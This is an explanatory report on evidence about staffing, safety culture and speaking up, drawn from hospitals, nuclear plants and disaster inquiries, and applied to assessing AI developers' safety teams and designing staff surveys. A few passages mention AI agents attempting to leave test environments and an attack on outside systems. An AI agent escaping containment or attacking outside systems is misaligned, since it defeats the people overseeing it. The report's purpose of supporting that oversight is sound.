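An AI developer that counts or surveys its testers wants to know whether having more testers or better survey results means fewer accidents. Hospitals offer the most data on this kind of question because they treat thousands of patients a year and record every death. Researchers have compared hospitals with different numbers of nurses, followed patients from shift to shift, and studied what happened when governments required hospitals to hire more nurses.

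### Reading an odds ratio

Most of these studies report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 of every 1,000 surgical patients die, the odds of death are 20 to 980, or 0.0204. An odds ratio of 1.07 multiplies those odds by 1.07, which gives 0.0218, or 21.4 deaths per 1,000 patients. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

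If each extra patient per nurse multiplies the odds of death by 1.07, going from four patients per nurse to eight multiplies the odds by 1.07 four times, an increase of 31%. A hospital with 20 deaths per 1,000 patients would then have about 26.

### Comparing hospitals with one another

The figure of 1.07 comes from *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, a 2002 study by Aiken, Clarke and colleagues. They linked a survey of 10,184 nurses to the records of 232,342 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Within 30 days of admission, 4,535 patients (2%) had died. Before adjustment, each extra patient per nurse was associated with 14% higher odds of death. Adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and operations reduced this to 9%, and also adjusting for the hospitals' size, teaching status and technology reduced it to 7%, with a 95%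 confidence interval from 3% to 12%. The researchers estimated that staffing every hospital at eight patients per nurse instead of four would mean 5 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

Half of the raw association therefore disappeared once the researchers adjusted for measured differences. The surgeons' skill, or other factors they could not measure, might explain some of the rest. The study also compared hospitals at only one time, and Aiken and colleagues accepted that poor outcomes could cause low staffing, for example if nurses left hospitals where patients did badly. Only 14 of the 168 hospitals had eight or more patients per nurse, so the 31% figure relies heavily on the pattern among hospitals in the middle of the range.

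The study found that each extra patient per nurse multiplied the odds of burnout by 1.23, which compounds to 2.29 over four patients. The researchers wrote that nurses with eight patients would be 2.29 times as likely to be badly exhausted as nurses with four, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference in probability when an outcome is common. If 30% of nurses with four patients were exhausted, an odds ratio of 2.29 would raise the share to about 50%, or 1.65 times as many. The two measures nearly agree for rare outcomes such as deaths. Burnout and plans to leave could well be common among AI safety staff too, so an assessor should report percentages for them.

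Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, repeated the comparison with 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals and found almost the same association, 6.8% higher odds of death for each extra patient per nurse. But here adjustment strengthened the association instead of weakening it. When the researchers adjusted only for differences between countries, the odds ratio was 1.005, which is essentially no association. It rose to 1.068 when they also adjusted for the patients' illnesses, the hospitals' features and the nurses' education.

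This may be because better-staffed European hospitals treat sicker patients, which would hide the benefit of having more nurses. If so, the adjusted figure is the right one, but the result then depends on the adjustments. Unadjusted comparisons between countries can be misleading. Spanish nurses had 12.7 patients each and Norwegian nurses 5.2, yet 1.3% of the surgical patients died in Spain and 1.5% in Norway.

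Hospitals that employ plenty of nurses may also employ plenty of doctors. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* took this into account in 137 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run the country's public hospitals. Once the analysis included doctors and support workers, deaths were no longer significantly associated with nurse staffing, but they were with the number of doctors. In a smaller group of trusts, where nurses had reported the staffing of their own wards, more nurses were again associated with fewer deaths. Trust-wide figures may be too coarse to describe staffing on individual wards, just as a company-wide safety headcount would be too coarse to describe the staffing of a team of 12 testers.

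Estimates from other places vary widely. *Research Linking Safe Patient Limits to Patient Safety*, by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, cites an Illinois study that found 16% more deaths per extra patient, and the union also reports 13% for New York. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, found that patients whose wards supplied more than 90% of the required nursing hours had a 59% lower risk of death than the other patients.

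Better staffing is unlikely to have caused all of that. The Catalan researchers measured coverage against each patient's needs, and dying patients usually need the most care. The sickest patients would therefore tend to have low coverage and a high risk of death even if extra nurses made no difference. The same problem affects the workload calculation for AI testers, because a model with more dangers needs more days of testing and so would tend to have both lower coverage and more incidents.

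### Following patients from shift to shift

*Nurse staffing and inpatient hospital mortality* (2011), by Jack Needleman and colleagues, studied a single large American teaching hospital, so it avoids comparing rich hospitals with poor ones. It covered 197,961 admissions and 176,696 eight-hour shifts in 43 units. The hospital set a staffing target for each shift, and the researchers counted the shifts that fell short by eight or more nursing hours, equivalent to at least one missing nurse. Each such shift raised a patient's hazard of death (the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given time) by 2%. According to Medical Xpress (2011), the average patient went through three such shifts, which together raised the risk by about 6%.

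A shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised the hazard of death by 4%, twice as much as a shift short of nurses. A fixed headcount can therefore hide a shortage when the workload changes.

The study's main weakness is that it covered a single hospital with an unusually low death rate, 61% of the rate expected for similar patients. A sudden run of very sick patients might also leave a unit short of nurses and cause more deaths, although the analysis adjusted for the characteristics of patients and units.

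A more recent British study, *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, followed 626,313 admissions to 185 units in four hospital trusts. The hazard of death was 8% higher for each of a patient's first five days on which registered nurses' hours were below the ward's own average. The researchers compared each ward with itself, so permanent differences between wards can't explain the result, but the study was still observational. It supports the finding that short-staffed days are more dangerous, but it doesn't show how many nurses would be enough, because a ward's average isn't necessarily a safe level.

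### What happened when the law changed staffing

Staffing laws provide a different kind of test because they make hospitals hire nurses whether or not their managers would have chosen to. In 2016, Queensland, Australia, introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 outside the policy, using the records of about 489,000 patients from before the change and two years after it.

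The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, although chance could explain that rise. If the odds would have risen equally in both groups without the policy, the policy lowered them by about 17%. The researchers also estimated that having one fewer patient per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7% (confidence interval 1% to 14%), close to the Pennsylvania result.

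This is the strongest single study in favour of more nurses, but it has weaknesses. The government chose which hospitals had to comply, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. With only one measurement before the law and one after it, the study can't show whether those that had to comply were already improving faster. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. Queensland's health department partly funded the study.

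The results from California are less encouraging. The state's required nurse staffing ratios took effect in 2004, and *How do hospitals respond to input regulation* (Raja, 2023) estimates that they added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day in general wards. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that had to hire nurses with hospitals that already met the standard. Patient-to-nurse ratios fell in the hospitals that had to hire, but patient safety, including the rate of death after a complication ("failure to rescue"), did not improve more there than in the others. Gaynor said the result did not necessarily mean that nurse staffing was unimportant (Medical Xpress, 2012).

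*Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that nursing hours per patient on general wards rose by 11.5% across the United States between 2004 and 2011. Comparing California only with itself before the law would therefore not have isolated the law's effect, so *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared its hospitals with those in states without a staffing law. Deaths after complications fell most in hospitals that had gained the most staff or were already well staffed, according to Becker's ASC Review's *California Nurse Ratio Bill Shows Mixed Quality Outcomes*. But some recorded infections rose faster in California than elsewhere. The researchers suggested that hospitals with more nurses might report infections better.

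AFT, an American union that represents nurses, supports ratios. Its *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy* argues that errors in measuring outcomes and faulty research design could well explain why some studies found no effect on falls and pressure sores. This is plausible for pressure sores, which a busy nurse may never record. It is less convincing for Cook and colleagues' result, because hospitals rarely fail to record a death, though they may well fail to record the complication before it.

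*Implications of the California nurse staffing mandate for other states* found lower mortality where workloads matched California's ratios. But it compared hospitals in three states with one another, so it has the same weaknesses as the Pennsylvania study and can't show what the law itself changed.

The studies of shifts and the Queensland result make it likely that nurse shortages cause some deaths. California's experience shows that requiring hospitals to hire more nurses won't necessarily save lives. Oregon introduced ratios in 2024 and tightened them on medical and surgical wards in June 2026, so it may provide another test.

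### The environment in which nurses work

*A Meta-Analysis of the Associations Between the Nurse Work Environment in Hospitals* (Lake, Sanders and colleagues, 2019) later pooled the results of separate studies on the Practice Environment Scale. It drew on 17 articles from 22 countries, covering 2,677 hospitals, 141 separately studied nursing units, 165,024 nurses and 1,368,420 patients. Its odds ratios mostly compare better environments with poor ones.

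| Outcome | Source of the outcome | Odds ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or failing safety grade | Nurses | 0.49 | 3 |
| Fair or poor quality of care on the ward | Nurses | 0.67 | 15 |
| Job dissatisfaction | Nurses | 0.68 | 16 |
| Intention to leave | Nurses | 0.72 | 8 |
| Burnout | Nurses | 0.74 | 17 |
| Doubt that patients can manage after discharge | Nurses | 0.78 | 12 |
| Death within 30 days | Patient records | 0.92 | 3 |
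| Adverse events, such as infections | Patient records | 0.92 | 3 |
| High rating of the hospital | Patients | 1.16 | 3 |

Nurses in better work environments had about half the odds of giving their hospital a poor safety grade, but their patients had only 8% lower odds of dying. At 20 deaths per 1,000, that would be a fall to 18.4. Some of this gap is expected, because patients' survival depends more on how ill they are than on how well managers treat nurses. Odds ratios also exaggerate differences in common outcomes, as the burnout example showed. But the nurses supplied both the environment score and the safety grade, which can inflate the link between them, so an assessor should give more weight to the result for deaths.

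The 8% figure is also uncertain, because it rests on three samples and one American study supplied 92% of all the patients in the meta-analysis. All 17 articles compared hospitals or units at a single point in time, so they can't show that improving the environment saves lives.

Strain among nurses is also linked to patient deaths when the data on each come from separate sources. *Leveraging the Work Environment to Minimize the Negative Impact of Nurse Burnout* combined burnout scores from 20,406 nurses with the records of 1.9 million patients. After adjustment, patients had 5% higher odds of death in hospitals where the average burnout score was one standard deviation higher. Overload on a ward could both exhaust nurses and endanger patients, so burnout may be a sign of the danger rather than its cause, but an assessor can still use it as a warning sign.

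In the American study that supplied most of Lake's patients, Aiken and colleagues (2011) examined whether extra nurses help more where the work environment is good. In hospitals with the best environments, having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 9% lower odds of death. The figure was 4% in average environments and almost zero in poor ones. This could help explain California's results, since a ratio law adds nurses without changing how managers treat them. But this study also compared hospitals at a single point in time, and those with good environments may have other strengths that help them use new staff better.

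Aiken, Smith and Lake found in 1994 that mortality was 4.6% lower in Magnet hospitals than in others, according to *An Integrated Analysis of Nurse Staffing and Related Variables*. Friese and colleagues found in 2015 that surgical patients were 7.7% less likely to die in Magnet hospitals, but found no gain from Magnet recognition itself. Kutney-Lee and colleagues compared hospitals over time and found that surgical deaths fell by 2.4 per 1,000 patients more in 11 hospitals that became Magnets than in hospitals that never did. The work environment improved in the same 11 hospitals as deaths fell, which is better evidence than a comparison at one time, although the sample is small.

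A stronger test would randomly assign some hospitals to improve their work environment, then compare deaths there with deaths in the other hospitals. Lake and colleagues noted that earlier reviews had called for studies of interventions. *The economics of implementing Magnet® designation*, which examines costs and benefits for German hospitals, relies largely on studies that compared hospitals at a single point in time.

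### What carries over to AI developers

For an AI company, the most useful part of this research is the probable explanation for the deaths. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death*, a review of studies of surgical patients, reports that short-staffed nurses deliberately leave out some care to finish the most urgent treatment. Patient teaching and discharge planning are among the tasks at risk, and the harm may appear only after the patient has gone home. Testers with too little time also have to choose what to leave out. An assessor can see what was left out by comparing the test plan with the finished tests, without waiting for an accident.

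The 7% figure from nursing can't be applied to AI safety teams. Nurses care for patients directly, and if a nurse misses a warning sign, usually one person suffers. A tester's mistake can reach every user of a model on the same day, or it may cause no harm because a later safeguard catches the fault or nobody tries to exploit it. Alignment researchers are even further from any single outcome, since their methods may affect models that the company hasn't yet designed. Nobody knows how much one more safety researcher would change the risk from a release.

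There are also far too few releases to calculate such a number. Suppose one release in five from well-staffed AI developers leads to a serious incident, and the odds are 31% higher at poorly staffed ones, matching the increase in the odds of death for surgical patients whose nurses have eight patients instead of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,250 releases in each group. If nine developers each made six releases a year, reaching the total of 2,500 would take about 46 years. The Pennsylvania study covered 4,535 deaths in 20 months of hospital records.

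Comparisons between AI developers would also have the European study's problem. The developers with the most capable models may have both the most safety staff and the most serious incidents, just as a hospital for very sick patients has many nurses and many deaths. In the raw figures, safety staff would then appear to do harm. Researchers can adjust for patients' illnesses because hospitals record them in standard codes, but AI developers have no agreed scale for how dangerous a model was before anyone tested it.

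A company can avoid some of these problems by copying the shift study. Before each release, it would write down how many days of testing the model needs. Afterwards, it would record how many days the team supplied and how many faults appeared once the model was in use. Faults are much more common than catastrophes, so a pattern might appear within a few years. Comparing releases from the same company controls for anything that stays constant there, such as a cautious founder, although later models will also be more capable and harder to test. Because a larger team will itself find more faults, the company would need to count only those it would have learned about regardless of the team's size, such as those that outside researchers report.

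The 2011 result on good and poor environments is also worth testing at AI companies. If it holds, a company that doubles its safety team without listening to the team's advice would gain very little. An assessor who finds a low headcount and a decision log full of rejected advice should therefore ask the company to deal with the rejections as well as hire more people.

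## Evidence on safety culture, speaking up and accidents

Researchers have spent decades studying whether workplaces that take safety seriously have fewer accidents, in industries from steel to nuclear power. Official inquiries have also examined what staff knew before several famous disasters.

### Safety climate and injuries

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of workers in industries such as steel, chemicals, offshore oil and health care. Groups and organisations with a better safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −.39 across 421 groups. (A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 means one measure always falls in step as the other rises.) Among 27,639 individual workers, the correlation was only −.14. Group averages are more informative because one worker's answers partly reflect her temperament, and any one worker is rarely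 injured.

Suppose an assessor compares two workplaces and guesses that the one with the better safety climate has fewer injuries. With no correlation, the guess would be right half the time. With a correlation of −.39, it would be right about 63% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. That is useful for deciding where to look first, but a poor basis for declaring one company safe and another dangerous.

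Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, so many could not show whether climate affected injuries or injuries affected climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after the climate survey from those that counted them before it. Climate correlated at −.24 with later injuries (about 450 groups), and injuries correlated at −.29 with later climate (251 groups). The difference is too small to show which effect is stronger, but both probably exist. A survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026, just after the Hugging Face attack, would have measured their reaction to the attack as well as the conditions that led to it.

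Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, which is a reason to repeat a survey instead of relying on an old one. Staff's belief that management was committed to safety was the most dependable predictor, at −.30. Some questionnaires included questions about how dangerous the job was, which exaggerated the link between past injuries and climate. A roofer with good managers can still truthfully call his work dangerous. An AI developer should likewise keep questions about how dangerous its models are out of its climate score.

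Workload is not consistently linked with injuries. In Christian and colleagues' data, pressure to work fast correlated at .07 with individual injuries and at .33 with injuries in groups, though the group figure comes from just three studies. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012), another meta-analysis, separates demands that people can see as a challenge from obstacles. Challenges had almost no association with injuries and a small one with near-misses, while obstacles were associated with more of both. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, found that the most harmful kind of demand differed between industries, but that in every industry a supportive environment explained more of the variation than any other resource. An assessor who records testers' hours should therefore also ask what obstacles they face and who helps them.

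### Nuclear plants

Most of this research concerns injuries to workers. An AI developer is more interested in whether a whole system fails, and the closest statistical evidence for that comes from nuclear power. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a 2010 survey of 2,876 staff at 63 of the 65 US nuclear power sites. They compared each site's average survey score with its performance that year and the next.

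| Measure of performance | Correlation with culture score, same year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37 | −.27 |
| Concerns reported to the regulator | −.21 (not significant) | −.36 |
| Inspection findings tied to wider weaknesses, such as poor problem-solving | −.39 | −.20 (not significant) |
| Human error rate | −.36 | −.22 (not significant) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 (not significant) | −.31 |
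| Rate of injuries to staff | .01 (not significant) | −.25 (not significant) |

Sites with better scores tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns in both years. With only 63 sites, the true correlation for 2011 could plausibly be anywhere between −.49 and −.02. The correlations for individual parts of the survey were even less reliable. Quality of training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −.46, but its correlation in 2011 was −.09.

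Morrow and colleagues reported 220 correlations. More than 90 were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, whereas chance alone would produce about 11. Many of the tests overlap because scores on different parts of the survey are correlated, but a pattern this consistent is still hard to attribute to chance. It could have another cause, since a well-funded plant may have both happier staff and better equipment.

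As with the hospital research, nobody could repeat this study on AI developers, because researchers would need about 134 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −.24.

### Hospitals and the problem of counting errors

Studies of hospitals' safety culture and harm to patients have produced mixed results. In a 2010 study of 179 US hospitals, Mardon and colleagues compared scores on the government's patient safety survey with rates of complications such as infections after surgery. Nearly all of the 15 relationships they tested were in the expected direction, but only seven were statistically significant. The same year, Rosen and colleagues found no relationship between overall safety climate and complications in 30 veterans' hospitals. About three-quarters of the 34 studies in a 2023 review by Vikan and colleagues linked better culture to less harm. That share may be too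 high, because researchers who find no link are less likely to publish.

A 2009 study of 91 hospitals by Singer and colleagues found that frontline staff's views of the safety climate predicted complications, while senior managers' views did not. Rosen's team also found that frontline answers matched complication rates more closely than managers' answers did. An AI developer should therefore report its testers' scores separately from their managers'.

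Recorded error counts may partly reflect how willing staff are to report mistakes. In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, who later wrote the psychological safety scale, compared drug errors in eight hospital units over six months. She expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors, but units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey scores, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses in the units with high recorded error rates talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in some of the other units expected punishment and kept quiet.

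Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them. She studied only eight units and arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. If she is right, incident counts can mislead anyone comparing teams, because they depend partly on willingness to report. Suppose one AI testing team makes 20 mistakes in a year and reports 16, while another makes 30 and reports 9. A manager who sees only the reports would think the second team made fewer mistakes.

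To correct for this, someone outside both teams can rerun a sample of their tests and list the mistakes. If the second team had already reported three of the ten mistakes the outsider finds, its reporting rate is about 30%, so its nine reports imply a total of about 30 mistakes. This estimate is rough because the mistakes an outsider can find may also be the ones staff most readily report.

### Changing what leaders do

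Correlations can't show whether improving the safety climate makes a company safer, so researchers have tried changing the climate. In a 2002 experiment at an equipment maintenance plant, Dov Zohar asked workers what their supervisors had recently talked to them about. Each week he told the supervisors and their managers how often safety had come up. Supervisors who received this feedback began to discuss safety more often, and minor injuries fell in their groups. Neither changed in the comparison groups.

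Zohar and Tal Polachek ran a randomised version in 2014. Over 12 weeks, supervisors in one group had two individual feedback sessions about how they combined safety and production in everyday conversation. Safety climate, workers' safety behaviour and independent audit scores all improved in that group but not in the other. Both studies were well designed, but the first measured minor injuries and the second didn't measure accidents.

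A manager can also make things worse by asking for concerns and then doing little about them. In a 2015 study, Anita Tucker and Sara Singer randomly chose hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers visited wards, watched the work and asked staff what needed fixing. On average, staff rated their ward's performance lower as a result. The programme went better where someone senior was responsible for solving the problems and where wards dealt with easy ones first. An AI developer's executives should decide who will act on safety staff's concerns before they start holding listening sessions.

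### Training staff to speak up

*See something, say something*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 50,856 participants, reports that workers voice safety concerns more often where leaders and colleagues support safety, and that those who speak up also tend to follow safety rules. This is consistent with the study of company hotlines, in which more internal reports were associated with fewer later lawsuits. But neither result shows that training people to speak up prevents accidents.

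Brief training in speaking up has had disappointing results in trials. In 2016 Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for a challenge. Those who had attended the workshop first were no more likely to speak up. A 2020 review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe found 14 interventions aimed at improving psychological safety or speaking up in health care, with mixed results.

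The most encouraging result comes from a much larger programme, in which the US veterans' health service trained surgical teams to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to hold briefings before operations and discussions afterwards. Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and by 7% in 34 that had not yet. The health service did not assign hospitals to the training at random, and the checklists used in the briefings may have prevented more deaths than the challenges did. The programme also changed teams' daily work, whereas the anaesthetists returned to the same operating theatres after one workshop.

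A newer randomised trial by Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe involved more than 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company. Managers who held regular individual meetings about each employee's needs improved psychological safety in their teams. An AI developer could copy this at little cost, but the trial did not test whether such meetings prevent accidents.

### Columbia

Inquiries into disasters can show in detail how a warning fails to change a decision. The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. NASA engineers saw this on film the next day and worried about the damage, but they could not assess it properly without pictures of the shuttle in orbit. They requested these through several routes, but managers cancelled the requests.

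Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers saw foam loss as a maintenance problem.

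NASA's safety staff could have taken up the engineers' concerns, but the board found that they attended the meetings and stayed passive. Much of their funding and staffing came from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended that an independent technical authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving headquarters direct authority over the programme's safety organisation.

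The investigators held more than 200 formal interviews and examined over 30,000 documents, but they did not survey staff. So they learned in detail what a few dozen people said and did, but not how many other engineers would have hesitated to send such an email.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a single faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. According to the House of Representatives committee that investigated, a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.

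Some of the engineers who knew about the simulator test were Boeing employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration had authorized to check the company's designs on its behalf. The committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator about the test. Boeing paid these engineers, and it was racing to compete with Airbus.

Boeing had evidence of the problem before the crashes. In a 2016 company survey of engineers who acted for the regulator, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee obtained the survey along with hundreds of thousands of pages of other records. Without figures from Airbus or earlier Boeing projects, we can't tell whether 39% was unusual.

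The expert panel that reported on Boeing in 2024 found that the company had reorganised the management of these engineers and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing could still punish them through their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had allowed the restart although staff had already reported faults in the instruments that measured the liquid level. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had cut budgets for years, and some staff feared retaliation if they reported safety problems.

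As at Boeing, a survey had shown signs of trouble beforehand. Consultants questioned staff at the refinery and reported in January 2005, about two months before the explosion. They found that people believed the company rewarded production and meeting the budget above everything else, and that many workers feared dying on the job. Managers received the report before the explosion but did not respond to it.

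After the explosion, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. About 7,500 people answered the panel's survey on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The panel also interviewed hundreds of staff and reviewed BP's audits. Cherry Point, in Washington state, scored best. Texas City scored badly, but so did Toledo, in Ohio, which had not had such an explosion. A survey of Texas City alone could easily have led readers to conclude that scores like these lead to disaster.

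### How far to trust each kind of evidence

That comparison is rare, because inquiries usually examine only the organisation that had the accident. If investigators found ignored warnings at nine out of ten companies that had disasters and at six out of ten that had none, discovering an ignored warning should raise an assessor's odds of a disaster by only half. If the figure for companies without disasters were one in ten, the odds should rise ninefold. Investigators almost never collect that figure, and it may be high, because in any large organisation somebody has probably objected to almost everything.

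Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Columbia's managers received the engineers' requests among many other messages, and earlier foam strikes had done no serious damage. The surveys at Boeing and Texas City are stronger evidence in this respect, since staff answered them before anyone knew what would happen.

The statistical studies include workplaces without accidents, so they avoid the inquiries' main weakness. But as in much of the nursing research, the same people often answered the survey and reported the outcome. Christian and colleagues found no sign that this inflated the results. Across groups, safety climate correlated at −.42 with injuries in medical and official records and at −.21 with injuries that workers reported themselves, though the −.21 figure comes from only two studies.

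Official records have a different bias. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If fear is greatest where the safety climate is worst, the most dangerous workplaces will look safer than they are, and the true association between safety climate and injuries may be stronger than the published one.

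A more serious limitation for an AI developer is that the surveys mostly concern common, minor injuries to the people who answer them. A tester who skips a test, unlike a worker who ignores a safety rule, is unlikely to be hurt as a result. The inquiries deal with harm of the relevant kind and scale, but there are few of them, and each describes an organisation that had already failed. The nuclear study falls between the two, and its findings agree with both. Together, this evidence makes it likely that staff who think managers put production before safety are often noticing a real danger, but it isn't enough to calculate how much the danger falls when a survey score rises.

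### What a low injury rate means

In 2004 BP's Texas City refinery recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry's average. Three major accidents there killed three people that year. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

Everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent most everyday injuries, while working alarms and well-maintained valves prevent explosions. A company can therefore cut its maintenance budget for years without everyday injuries becoming more common. The nuclear results fit this explanation, since a site's overall culture score correlated significantly with its unplanned shutdowns in both years but not with its injury rate in either.

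Beus and colleagues argue that minor injuries often come before serious ones. This is reasonable when both have the same cause, as when several workers slip on a staircase before one is seriously hurt. Texas City had warnings of this kind too. Flammable material had escaped from the same part of the unit eight times in earlier years, and the tower had overfilled during most restarts. These events were much better evidence of the explosion risk than the number of minor injuries.

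An AI developer that wants early warning should count events that could have led to the particular disaster it fears. If it fears that its agents will attack outside systems, it should count every attempt they make to leave a test environment, including those that a safeguard stopped. That count should include the suspicious activity that OpenAI's responders noticed two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but not rude or inaccurate chatbot answers.

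## Running a staff survey in an AI safety team

An assessor has to ask testers whether they had time to look for faults other than agents' escape attempts, and whether anyone kept quiet about a fault, because she can't learn either from a count of escape attempts. No AI developer appears to have published a survey of its own safety culture, although the EU's code of practice mentions staff surveys. A company that wants to run one therefore has to adapt questions from other industries and test them on its own staff.

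### Earlier attempts to ask AI staff

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the national-security risks of AI. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reports that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published some of the employees' concerns without naming them or their companies. One employee thought their company's containment measures were too weak for the very capable AI it might soon build. Many technical staff privately judged their laboratories' security inadequate against sustained attempts to steal their technology.

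Employees probably told Gladstone things they would not have said in public. Gladstone's chief executive said many of them expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. But without company names, nobody could check or fix a particular problem, and a selection of quotations can't show how many colleagues agreed.

On-camera interviews have a stronger bias. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of AI developers and has published 12. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety team members are over-represented.

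AIWI's 2026 survey, developed with Coventry University, comes closer to what an assessor needs. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer a five-minute core questionnaire, a ten-minute extended one, or both. AIWI says the survey covers awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and channels for disclosure. It runs on LimeSurvey, an outside service, and doesn't track IP addresses. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer.

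Anonymity makes it harder to keep impostors out. AIWI checks how people reached the survey, looks for inconsistent navigation, and asks trivial questions that only company insiders should be able to answer. Afterwards it removes responses that show signs of bad faith, such as contradictory answers. These checks should stop a casual prankster, but probably not a former employee. They also require some data collection. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it stores nothing that identifies a person, but a nervous employee could reasonably see a contradiction. A company running its own survey should list exactly what it records.

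AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results will probably be better evidence of which barriers exist than of how common those barriers are, because AIWI recruits volunteers instead of inviting everyone on a staff list. AIWI also says it won't compare or rank companies. That gives employees less reason to flatter their employer, but it also means the survey won't provide a score for someone assessing a single company.

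Other surveys had different respondents or subjects. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts, some of them from AI developers, which safety practices they supported, not what their workplaces were like (*Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's framework mentioned surveying employees, but the purpose was to collect their forecasts of AI progress. The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaire to companies, which seven outside reviewers then grade on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). University of Manchester researchers have studied what stops AI engineers from acting on ethical risks and plan a larger survey, according to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented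 by AI*.

### Deciding what the survey is for and who runs it

The assessor should write down the decision the survey will inform before she writes any questions. For example, a board that has to approve the next release date could agree in advance to ask for a later date if more than a third of testers say that management cut their testing time on the last release. She can then leave out any question whose answer would not affect a decision. The board should also decide who receives the results and when, because managers who see bad figures first have time to prepare excuses.

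The company's lawyers are a poor choice to run the survey. They would have the same conflict of interest as when they handle whistleblowers' reports, which OpenAI's lawyers do according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* They might also argue later that legal privilege lets the company keep the results secret. The personnel department has less of a conflict, but it helps decide pay and dismissals.

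A university or specialist firm is a better host for the survey, as long as the contract protects the host's independence. The contract should bar the company from seeing individual answers, set a minimum group size for reported results, and fix a publication date. Outside hosting is useful even at a company with honest managers, because AIWI's account of OpenAI searching staff messages and email to trace a leak gives employees elsewhere a reason to distrust a form on their employer's own system.

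### Fourteen sample questions

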